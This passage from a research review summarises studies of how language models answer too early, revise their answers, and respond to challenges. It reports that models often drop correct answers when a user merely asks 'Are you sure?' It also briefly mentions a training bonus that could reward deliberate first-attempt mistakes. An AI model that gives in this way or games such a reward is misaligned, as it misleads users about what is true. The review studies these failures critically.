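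Telling the models to wait had a limited effect. In tests with 4 to 16 turns, more than 55 per cent of first answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model adapted for medicine, answered 99.9 per cent of cases when it had seen only the question and the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.7 per cent of cases and GPT-5-mini in 5.9 per cent.

These are the percentages of correct answers for seven of the models on the largest group, 600 cases from medical exam questions:

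| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last | Question first: cases with no final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 0.2 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 0.0 |
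| Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 53.0 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 | 27.2 |

Claude's scores with the question first must exclude the cases it declined to answer, since it could not have got 93.2 per cent of all cases right while declining 21.7 per cent of them.

The models' first answers were much worse than the answers they gave when they had the whole case, but GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-5-mini corrected a wrong first answer in 20 per cent of cases and abandoned a right one in 1.7 per cent. Its final accuracy was about the same when the question came last, so its early answers did almost no lasting harm.

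Med42-70B and Qwen2.5-3B did not recover. Med42-70B got 68.3 per cent right after committing to an answer early and 79.0 per cent when the question came last. Qwen2.5-3B changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Both models saw the same evidence in the same order in the two versions, so having the question early, or having already answered it, hurt them. Qwen3-4B, which is also small, scored about the same in both versions, so size alone does not explain the difference.

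Fang and colleagues conclude that committing early prevents models from correcting themselves. Their results for the commercial models suggest otherwise, because those models committed early and then corrected most of their errors. These corrections came after new evidence, so they do not count as intrinsic self-correction.

Laboratory results made models answer sooner. Fang and colleagues took 249 cases and moved the laboratory results to the second, fifth or tenth of ten turns. When the results came in the second turn, models gave 75 per cent of their first answers in that turn. The share was 13.9 per cent when the results came in the fifth turn and 8.3 per cent when they came in the tenth. Some of this decline is inevitable, because a model that has already answered cannot give its first answer later.

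Several differences could explain why these models recovered and the models Laban and Hayashi tested did not. The commercial models are newer. A multiple-choice answer is also a single letter that a model can simply replace, whereas a model tends to extend a program it has already written. Laban and Hayashi expected classification tasks to cause less trouble than tasks that require a long answer.

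Smaller models can recover on longer answers too. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on 423 sharded conversations about maths, short Python functions and sentences that describe data. By default, the models answered too early in 92 to 99 per cent of the conversations. When a separate program prompted them to ask questions at certain points, they still sometimes answered too early, but those conversations succeeded about as often as the rest, within 4 percentage points for every model. Kamiński and colleagues attribute this to the models revising their answers once the remaining information arrived. This result is hard to reconcile with Laban and Hayashi's table, in which the earliest attempts scored less than half as much as the latest. Neither study randomly assigned models to answer early,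 so neither shows how much of the loss the early answer causes.

### Why models answer instead of asking

A model could avoid guessing by asking for the missing information. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that post-training discourages this. In the usual method, raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. The benefit of a clarifying question appears only in a later reply, which the raters never see, so they may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much. For example, a model asked about "football" may pick one sport and answer about that.

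The researchers tested a remedy in which simulated users answered the model's question, and the ranking depended on whether the model's next reply gave them what they wanted. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ambiguous factual questions. Compared with the usual ranking, this one improved scores by 4 to 5 per cent on a measure that combines how many of the expected answers a model found with how many of its own were right. The gain is evidence that models can learn to ask better questions from rankings based on later replies, but it does not show that ordinary rankings caused the habit of answering too early.

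*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people who gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations in recorded conversations. For each message these people sent, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version given the same preceding conversation. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional-support conversations, the human supporters asked a clarifying question in about 3 per cent of messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

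Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of this gap to training on preferences. In the emotional-support conversations, a version of Mistral asked follow-up questions in 20.0 per cent of messages before preference training and 16.0 per cent after it, but the margins of error overlap. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 per cent, and clarifying questions stayed below 1 per cent. Two versions of GPT-3.5 provide a stronger hint. The version that follows single instructions asked follow-up questions in 29 per cent of messages, about as often as people did, while the chat version did so in 11 per cent. OpenAI has not published enough about these models for us to know which difference in training mattered.

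Prompting can make a model ask questions it would not ask by default. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When? (2026)* reports an experiment in which a model that answered before asking a minimum number of questions had its answer rejected and was told to ask again. One Qwen model then finished with enough information to answer 9.7 percentage points more often, and a larger one 25.7 points more often. The change had no significant effect on GPT-OSS-20B or GPT-5-mini. At least for the Qwen models, part of the problem was that they stopped asking too soon.

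Asking for clarification at the right time does not always improve a model's answers. Kamiński and colleagues compared models answering by default with models that used the true labels to ask a question exactly when information was still missing. This perfect timing helped three of the four models but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 76.4 to 72.1 per cent. The researchers concluded that the remaining difficulty was mostly in how models used the user's reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a study that trained models on conversations about financial documents, also concluded that answering well after a clarification matters at least as much as deciding to ask for one.

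It is also unclear whether a model that answers too early has any internal sign that something is missing. Kamiński and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether the user had said enough. It scored about 0.93, where chance is 0.5, but a simple classifier that used only the words in the user's messages scored 0.91. The probe may therefore have picked up little more than the wording, so the result is weak evidence that the model could recognise an incomplete request.

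### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Laban and Hayashi read 200 of their sharded conversations to check the simulation. The simulated user revealed exactly one piece of the request in 96 per cent of its messages, and the software classified 95 per cent of the model's replies correctly. They judged that about 2 per cent of conversations had errors serious enough to affect the result, far too few to explain the drop in performance.

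Laban and Hayashi argue that their simulated conversations were easier than real ones because the first message always stated the goal, the simulated user provided all the information by the end, and that user never gave up or misunderstood. They conclude that the losses in real conversations are probably larger than those they measured.

Real conversations may not be harder for models than the simulated ones, because the simulation also left out things that help. Someone who reads that Jay needs 3 hours might tell the model that its answer is wrong because it ignores the melting. The simulated user only had to supply the next piece of the request. Real users might also give most of the details at once, although the two-piece test suggests that this would not help much unless they gave them all. Laban and Hayashi cite a study by Chang, Anderson and Hofman in which people had to pass on a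 complete instruction through a chat, and gave all of it only 34 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that requests are often incomplete, but does not show whether the missing details arrive one by one.

The design of the scripted user can also change a result considerably. When Kamiński and colleagues replaced a user who could not answer questions with one who could, the same method for getting models to ask questions succeeded 10 percentage points more often with Qwen3.5-9B and 19 points more often with Granite, an IBM model. Both gains were larger than the gap between that method and the models' default behaviour (7 points worse for Qwen3.5-9B and 8 points better for Granite). Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting each case in a fixed sequence, but their models could not ask for a missing test result.

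## Asking a model to check its own answer

In the tests described so far, a model could have revised its answer, but nobody asked it to. In intrinsic self-correction, researchers ask the model to revise its answer, still without telling it whether it was right.

According to early reports, asking a model to check its own answer worked well. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) doubted these reports in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, arguing that a model that can find the right answer on a second look should usually be able to give it on the first.

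### Early reports of success

Huang and colleagues traced much of the reported improvement to how researchers had set up their tests. Two methods from 2023, RCI and Reflexion, compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as the model was right, so revision could not lower the score.

When Huang and colleagues used the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. Most of that gain requires no ability to spot mistakes. If a model replaced each wrong answer with one of the other four options at random, a quarter of its remaining wrong answers would become right in each round. That would add 6 points in the first round and 4.5 in the second, or about 11 of the 14 points gained.

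Self-Refine, another method from 2023, had a different flaw. In one of its tasks, a model had to write text containing all of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not make clear that every word was required, but the review prompt asked which ones were missing. Self-Refine's developers reported that coverage rose from 44 to 67 per cent. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8 per cent on its first attempt, and revising with Self-Refine's prompts then lowered the score to 75.1.

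The same paper also reports a test in which copies of a model criticised one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 each gave an initial answer and then answered again in two rounds of debate, making nine answers in all. This method got 83.0 per cent of a set of school maths problems right, while taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2 per cent.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), turned objections like these into rules for a fair test. The model's first answer must be the best it can give with the information available to it. If a model may search the web only while revising, for example, the test will overstate its ability to revise, because the same search could have improved its first answer.

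### Scores after an unaided review

Huang and colleagues then removed the correct answers from the procedure. They asked the model a question, told it to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then told it to improve its answer based on those problems. They used CommonSenseQA, GSM8K (school maths problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). In the review prompt for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, they instead told the model that the answer could be correct or incorrect.

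| Model | Test | First answer (% right) | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
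| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No score improved, but the size of the loss varied widely. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test (100 for HotpotQA), so GPT-4-Turbo's final drop on CommonSenseQA was two questions. With another review prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell by one question. The losses for Llama-2, and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, are far too large to be due to chance. All these models are from 2023.

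In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. Asked to find problems in its answer, it correctly worked out that yogurt for two days costs $5, or $2.50 a day, but then multiplied $2.50 by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50.

When asked to check its answers on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7 per cent of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake. Huang and colleagues conclude that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. They suggest that accuracy fell more on CommonSenseQA because its wrong options often look partly relevant, so a model told to find problems can easily switch to another option.

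### How accuracy falls while some errors are fixed

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, reran the CommonSenseQA test on a later version of GPT-3.5 and counted each kind of change in its answers. They used Huang and colleagues' prompts, a second set that asked the model whether its answer was correct, and a third that avoided words such as "problems", "correct" and "incorrect".

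| 1,221 questions | "Find problems" | "Is it correct?" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 927 | 927 | 927 |
| Right answers made wrong | 149 | 57 | 11 |
| Wrong answers made right | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong answers changed to other wrong ones | 43 | 39 | 17 |
| Right after review | 810 | 886 | 928 |
| Accuracy, from 75.9% | 66.3% | 72.6% | 76.0% |

With the first set of prompts, GPT-3.5 changed 149 of its 927 right answers (16 per cent) to wrong ones and fixed 32 of its wrong answers (11 per cent). This left it with 810 right answers, 117 fewer than before. Even if the two rates had been equal, it would have lost more right answers than it gained, because it started with about three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

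In general, if a share *a* of the first answers are right, revision raises accuracy only when

rate of fixing wrong answers ÷ rate of spoiling right answers > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

For GPT-3.5 here, the right-hand side is 927 ÷ 294, or about 3.2. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, which started at 95.5 per cent accuracy, it is about 21. A model with better first answers has to be more selective about which ones it changes.

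### Neutral wording and zero temperature

Liu and colleagues argue that models can correct themselves if the prompts don't hint that the answer is right or wrong and the temperature is zero. Their neutral prompt asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer, and then to answer the original question. Under these conditions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B improved by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points over six tests combined.

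Their argument about temperature concerns how the model decides whether its first answer was right. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, it says "no" 40% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.69, and at zero the model always says "yes". If the more probable verdict is usually right, a higher temperature produces more wrong verdicts.

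GPT-3.5 followed this pattern on CommonSenseQA. With the neutral prompt, review raised its accuracy by 0.08 points at a temperature of 0 and lowered it by 1.89 points at a temperature of 1. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the order of the models' replies. GPT-3.5 usually gave its verdict before its reasons, while GPT-4-Turbo reasoned first, so its verdict largely restated what it had already written. GPT-3.5's verdict was another early commitment, like the initial Yes or No that led to further errors in Zhang and colleagues' study.

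The wording of the prompt mattered more than the temperature. In Liu and colleagues' own test, Huang and colleagues' prompts still lowered GPT-3.5's score by 9.6 points at a temperature of zero. Llama-2's drop of more than 20 points also occurred at a temperature of zero.

The gains are weak evidence that models can find their mistakes. On CommonSenseQA, the neutral prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by one question out of 1,221. The model fixed 12 of its 294 errors and left almost all its other answers unchanged.

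Models tended to gain more from checking their answers when their first answers were unusually poor. GPT-4-Turbo rose from 81.0 to 84.5 per cent on 200 CommonSenseQA questions at temperature zero, but at 0.3 its first answers were already 86.5 per cent right. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 improved from 74.5 to 88.6 per cent on GSM8K, but the 3-billion version scored 85.2 per cent on its first attempt. Checking may have recovered answers that the larger model would normally have given the first time. For this reason, Kamoi and colleagues insist on starting from the best possible first answer.

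### Finding an error and fixing it

A model may revise badly because it cannot find its mistake, or because it finds the mistake but cannot correct it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023).

Researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake in each. The tasks were deliberately simple, such as sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, and doing multi-step arithmetic. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step while sorting four words. The people who marked the mistakes had no special expertise and agreed with each other almost perfectly.

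Five models had to name the step with the first mistake or say there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.87 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 never reached 15 per cent overall. Asking about every step separately helped GPT-4 find mistakes, but longer checks led models to report mistakes in solutions that had none.

Tyen and colleagues also used the models' replies to judge whether each solution's final answer was right. Since 85 per cent of the solutions had wrong answers, calling every solution wrong would score 78 on their measure. Of the 60 combinations of model, task and prompt they tested, 40 scored lower.

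Models were much better at correcting mistakes than at finding them. When a model was told where the mistake was and continued from there, its accuracy rose on all five tasks, with little damage to solutions that were already right. A small classifier trained on examples from other tasks was also better at finding mistakes than a large model that was prompted to find them.

GPT-4 was checking PaLM 2's work in this experiment, so a preference for its own answers cannot explain why it missed so many errors. Some failures of self-correction may therefore have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) similarly reports that models struggled to locate mistakes in other people's maths solutions, even with a correct solution for comparison.

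Kamoi and colleagues reached the same diagnosis after reviewing the literature published up to May 2024. They found that the bottleneck was producing reliable feedback, and that no study had shown a model correcting itself through prompts alone on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to checking, such as those whose answers have separate parts that a model can verify one by one. Revision also worked when reliable feedback came from outside the model, such as from running a program.

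### Challenging a right answer

A user who doubts an answer often just asks "Are you sure?" In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects models' answers. In their FlipFlop experiment, ten models from 2023 answered questions from seven tests with fixed answer choices, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. If the reply was unclear, the user asked for a final answer. The experiment included 67,640 conversations.

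On average, models changed their answer 46 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The wording of the challenge had a large effect:

| Challenge | Answers changed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5 | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3 | −8.1 |
| The user has a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0 | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher said the answer was wrong | 54.4 | −22.8 |
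| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3 | −22.9 |

None of these challenges contains an argument. The PhD is also irrelevant to most of the questions, which covered subjects such as science and law.

Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3 per cent of its wrong answers and 10.4 per cent of its right ones, so its changes carried some information about which answers were wrong. But it started at 88.4 per cent accuracy, where the formula above requires changing wrong answers nearly 8 times as often as right ones to break even, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

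Some models also seem to switch to a default answer. On a test of whether a summary agreed with its source, eight of the ten models mostly changed from "consistent" to "inconsistent", while about 95 per cent of GPT-4's changes were from "inconsistent" to "consistent".

These results differ from hallucination snowballing, in which GPT-4 invented flights to support a wrong answer, because the user's messages were different. When GPT-4 explained its wrong answer about a route, nothing in the user's message suggested that the answer was wrong, so the most natural continuation was to justify it. In the FlipFlop experiment, the user's last message casts doubt on the answer, so a natural continuation is to apologise and give a new answer. Models apologised in most conversations where the user cited a teacher.

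In both cases, the decision to keep or change the answer depends too little on whether it is right. Such a model will persist with an error until someone objects, but an objection will make it give up a correct answer just as readily. The same problem appears within a single model on CommonSenseQA, where GPT-3.5 changed 224, 112 or 40 of the same 1,221 answers, depending only on how the researchers worded the request. It also matters whether the model can see its earlier answer and whether an error is in its own message or the user's, as in Tsui's tests of the self-correction blind spot.

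Laban and colleagues suggest that users rarely challenge the assistant in training data, and that when they do, the assistant is usually wrong, so models learn to give in. To test this, they trained Mistral-7B on 10,000 artificial conversations, half of which required the model to stand by its answer and half to correct it. The best version combined three kinds of task, 40 different challenges and ordinary instruction data, and it cut the average loss of accuracy from 9.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest tests and challenges, which were left out of the training, the model still lost 12.9 points. Training on only one kind of task made the losses worse.

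They also point out that a model that never changed its answer would lose no accuracy in their experiment and so get a perfect score. Being hard to sway is therefore not evidence that a model can correct itself.

### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach models directly to correct their own answers. They used their method, SCoRe, to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems and Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming. After the model's first attempt, they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct the error if there was one.

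Researchers first tried simpler approaches. One trained the model on its own successful corrections, and another trained it on wrong solutions paired with right ones. Neither taught the model much about correcting itself, for two reasons. Learning to correct a fixed set of old mistakes did not make a model better at correcting the new ones it made after training. Models also learned to give the best first answer they could and then repeat it with few or no changes.

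Ordinary reinforcement learning had the second problem too. On the training problems, a model gets the same reward for answering correctly at first and repeating the answer as for answering wrongly and then fixing it. The first and second attempts improved together, and the gap between them did not grow.

SCoRe has two stages:

1. **Separate the attempts.** The model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training. It can therefore improve only by changing what it does on the second attempt.
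2. **Reward progress.** The model now earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus on the second equal to 10 × (second score − first score), where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A corrected error earns 11, a repeated right answer 1, a repeated wrong answer 0, and a spoiled right answer −10.

Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer received no credit for a later correction. Otherwise, the bonus might have encouraged the model to make deliberate mistakes on the first attempt so that it could fix them.

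The results on 500 maths problems, converted from percentages into numbers of problems, were:

| Model | Right at first | Right made wrong | Wrong made right | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash before training | 263 | 79 | 23 | 207 |
| Trained on pairs of wrong and right solutions | 262 | 18 | 27 | 271 |
| SCoRe | 300 | 7 | 29 | 322 |

Before SCoRe training, revision left the model with 56 fewer right answers, and after training it left the model with 22 more. Kumar and colleagues report this 78-problem improvement as 15.6 percentage points. Of the 78, 72 come from spoiling fewer right answers and only 6 from fixing more wrong ones. The prompt may also have contributed to the losses before training, since Liu and colleagues count it among those that push a model to change its answer. On maths, SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The trained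 model also fixed a larger share of its remaining errors, 14.5 per cent compared with about 10 per cent before.

The evidence of real correction was stronger in programming. On HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, SCoRe raised the share of problems that the model fixed on its second attempt from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent. The share where it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one fell from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4 per cent on the first attempt to 64.6 per cent on the second.

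Revision raised SCoRe's maths score by 4.4 points, but removing either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved that gain. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model only to give good first answers, its first attempts scored 61.8 per cent, slightly better than SCoRe's, but revision lowered its score by 2.4 points. Training a model to give better answers does not necessarily teach it to revise them.

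Kumar and colleagues also addressed the objection that extra attempts require extra computation. With 32 solutions per problem, generating them all independently and taking the most common answer improved accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the solutions as first attempts and the other half as revisions improved it by 10.5 points. But they trained the model for only one revision. When they let it continue for ten attempts, its score rose slightly after the second and then levelled off, while the untrained model never did better than on its first attempt.

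## First explanation: the model favours an answer because it is its own

An earlier answer can influence a model's next reply through its content or simply by being in the context. The first explanation for persistence is that the model also gives the answer extra weight because the answer is its own.

To test this, researchers compare conversations that contain the same answer but attribute it to different authors. If ownership matters, the model should keep the answer more often, or be more confident in it, when the answer is attributed to it. If only the answer's wording and its presence in the conversation matter, the attribution should make no difference.

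An answer can be the model's own in several senses. The model may have generated the words, the words may appear in an assistant turn, or the prompt may attribute them to the model. Experimenters can vary these separately, so studies of ownership do not all test the same thing.

### Dissonance and self-perception

The explanation borrows from two theories of why people come to agree with what they have already said or done. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict. They reduce it by changing whichever is easier to change, often the belief, because they cannot undo the action. In the 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed a rival theory, self-perception, in which people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an outsider would. Someone who has argued for a view may therefore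 conclude that they hold it.

Cognitive dissonance theory is hard to apply to a language model because it requires something like discomfort. Self-perception theory is easier to apply because it requires only a record of past behaviour, which a model has in its context.

Models do not always show these human patterns when they play people. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) simulated psychology experiments with actors run by language models. Some actors reasoned through the steps of one of three classic theories of attitude change. A minimal actor, which skipped these steps, did not change its attitude in any condition.

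### Showing or hiding the first answer

The most detailed evidence for this explanation comes from experiments that Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere first reported in 2025. They found a choice-supportive bias, meaning that a model becomes more confident in an answer because it has already chosen it.

Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and had two steps:

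1. **First choice.** The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options.
2. **Advice and final choice.** The model saw the question again, along with advice from a second language model. The prompt stated how accurate this adviser was. The advice agreed with the first choice, disagreed with it or was neutral. The model then made a final choice.

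In half of the conditions, the researchers showed the model its first answer in the second step, and in the other half they left it out. Unlike a person, a model doesn't remember its first answer unless the answer is shown to it, so the researchers could measure the effect of seeing it.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0 per cent of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2 per cent of the time if it was visible. When the advice was neutral or agreed with it, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

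Kumaran and colleagues also calculated how confident an ideal reasoner would be, given the model's initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy. This table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first choice was above or below that level on average:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

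When Gemma could not see its first answer and the advice was neutral, its confidence was almost exactly right, so the two-step procedure did not itself distort it. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence was closer to the ideal if it could see its first answer. Seeing the answer raised its confidence more than its overreaction to the advice lowered it, which left it slightly overconfident.

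Three other models also changed their answers less often when they could see them. Averaged over all types of advice, the difference was 16.7 percentage points for the larger Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The effect in GPT-4o depended heavily on the advice. When the advice was neutral, GPT-4o changed 35.2 per cent of its hidden answers and 0.7 per cent of its visible ones. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 87.9 per cent of its hidden answers and 83.8 per cent of its visible ones, so seeing its answer made it hardly any more resistant to an objection. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, could not use the advice properly and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed.

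### Copying, context and authorship

The difference between hidden and visible answers shows that the earlier text matters, but not that the model favours an answer because it is its own. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tested three alternatives.

The model might have copied the earlier answer without considering the question again. One experiment tested this by asking Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replacing its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of the inserted wrong answers and only 8.8 per cent of its own right ones, so it was still processing the question. However, it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, which shows that the presence of an answer had some effect even on a task it could do perfectly.

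The second possibility was that models rely more on text in the context than on facts learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 pairs of cities and latitudes in the context, so that it held both the earlier answer and the facts needed to check it. Gemma changed its answer 17.2 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 33.2 per cent when it could not. The paper's main text describes this bias as about as large as in the original experiment, but a caption in the supplement describes it as significantly smaller.

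Since the bias persisted, a preference for context over stored knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The model may still have favoured whatever was easiest to use within the context. The first answer was a direct reply to the question, while the fact that could contradict it was one of 400 entries in a list.

In the third experiment, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer had come from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3 and 33.2 per cent of cases in the two conditions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own.

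This is the best evidence for the explanation, but the new prompt changed two things. It attributed the answer to another model and described that model's accuracy as unknown, which is itself a reason for Gemma to give the answer less weight.

Kumaran and colleagues propose that models have a drive towards self-consistency, and suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that led to it. On this second idea, which is close to Bem's, a model that sees "A" in its own turn treats it as a sign that it had good reason to choose A. They compare this with an experiment in which people judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. The participants' estimates shifted towards their earlier judgement.

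### Too much weight on contrary advice

A model's preference for its own answers cannot explain why it drops a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a second bias, which makes models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them.

Suppose a model has confidence *p* in its choice between two options, and an adviser who is right with probability *a* recommends the other option. An ideal reasoner's new confidence in the first choice is

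*p*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

This falls below one half only if *p* is less than *a*. The reasoner should therefore switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it was. With an initial confidence of 0.8 and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time, its confidence should fall to about 0.63, and it should keep its answer.

Gemma switched far too readily when its answer was hidden. It changed its mind at least half the time unless its initial confidence was above these levels:

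| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence above which an ideal reasoner keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two options is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should not change the model's confidence. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it 1.10 times as far. Gemma still overreacted when its first answer was visible, with a ratio of 2.0 after the researchers adjusted for the confidence it gained from seeing that answer.

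Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential, but they did not compare models with and without that training. A general habit of agreeing with others would not fit their results, because it should also have made advice that supported the model's answer too influential.

Together, the two biases could explain both persistence and giving in. But they could also be made to fit almost any result after the fact, since one makes a model more likely to keep its answer and the other makes it more likely to switch. To guard against this, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model of both biases to Gemma's answers on factual questions with four options. They then used it to predict Gemma's answers on multiple-choice maths problems, and the predictions were close.

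### Changing only the name on the answer

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tests how attributing a position to different speakers affects a model's answers. Wang and Koch asked eight models to respond on a scale from 1 to 7 to 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. They then chose a position that each model had not preferred and described it as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. They counted a model as having adopted the position if it now gave that position a higher probability than the answer it had originally preferred.

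In three of the models, attribution made a large difference. The table shows how often each one adopted the inserted position, in per cent:

| Model | "Your" previous answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100 | 100 | 61 |

The other five models were much less susceptible. They adopted a position presented as their own between 12 per cent (GPT-5.4) and 42 per cent (Qwen-3.7-Max) of the time. All five still adopted such a position more often than one presented as another AI's, by 5 to 27 percentage points.

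Wang and Koch also tested which words in the prompt led models to adopt the position. The prompt said "Note that your previous answer was", followed by the position, and they tried versions without "Note that", without "your", and without either. Across the four models tested, removing "your" significantly reduced adoption and removing "Note that" did not, but the pattern varied between models. GPT-4o adopted the position 80.6 per cent of the time with both phrases, 24.2 per cent with only "your", and 13.3 per cent with only "Note that". In GPT-5.4, none of the changes made much difference.

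These results show that even a false claim of ownership can affect a model's answer, but not that the model is defending the position. A moral dilemma has no correct answer, so the question is about the model's own judgement, and "your previous answer was 5" is direct evidence of that judgement. A model could use this evidence without any preference for consistency.

A follow-up test supports that interpretation. Wang and Koch took the cases where a model had adopted the inserted position and presented an argument for its original view. Seven of the eight models kept the inserted position in 26 to 47 per cent of cases, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86 per cent. The position's supposed source no longer mattered, and GPT-4o kept the position about 24 per cent of the time whatever the source. If a model defended positions because they were its own, it should have defended the ones labelled "your" more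 strongly. Wang and Koch describe the persistence as commitment, but they ran the second test as a separate request that restated the inserted position, so the model had no record of having adopted it.

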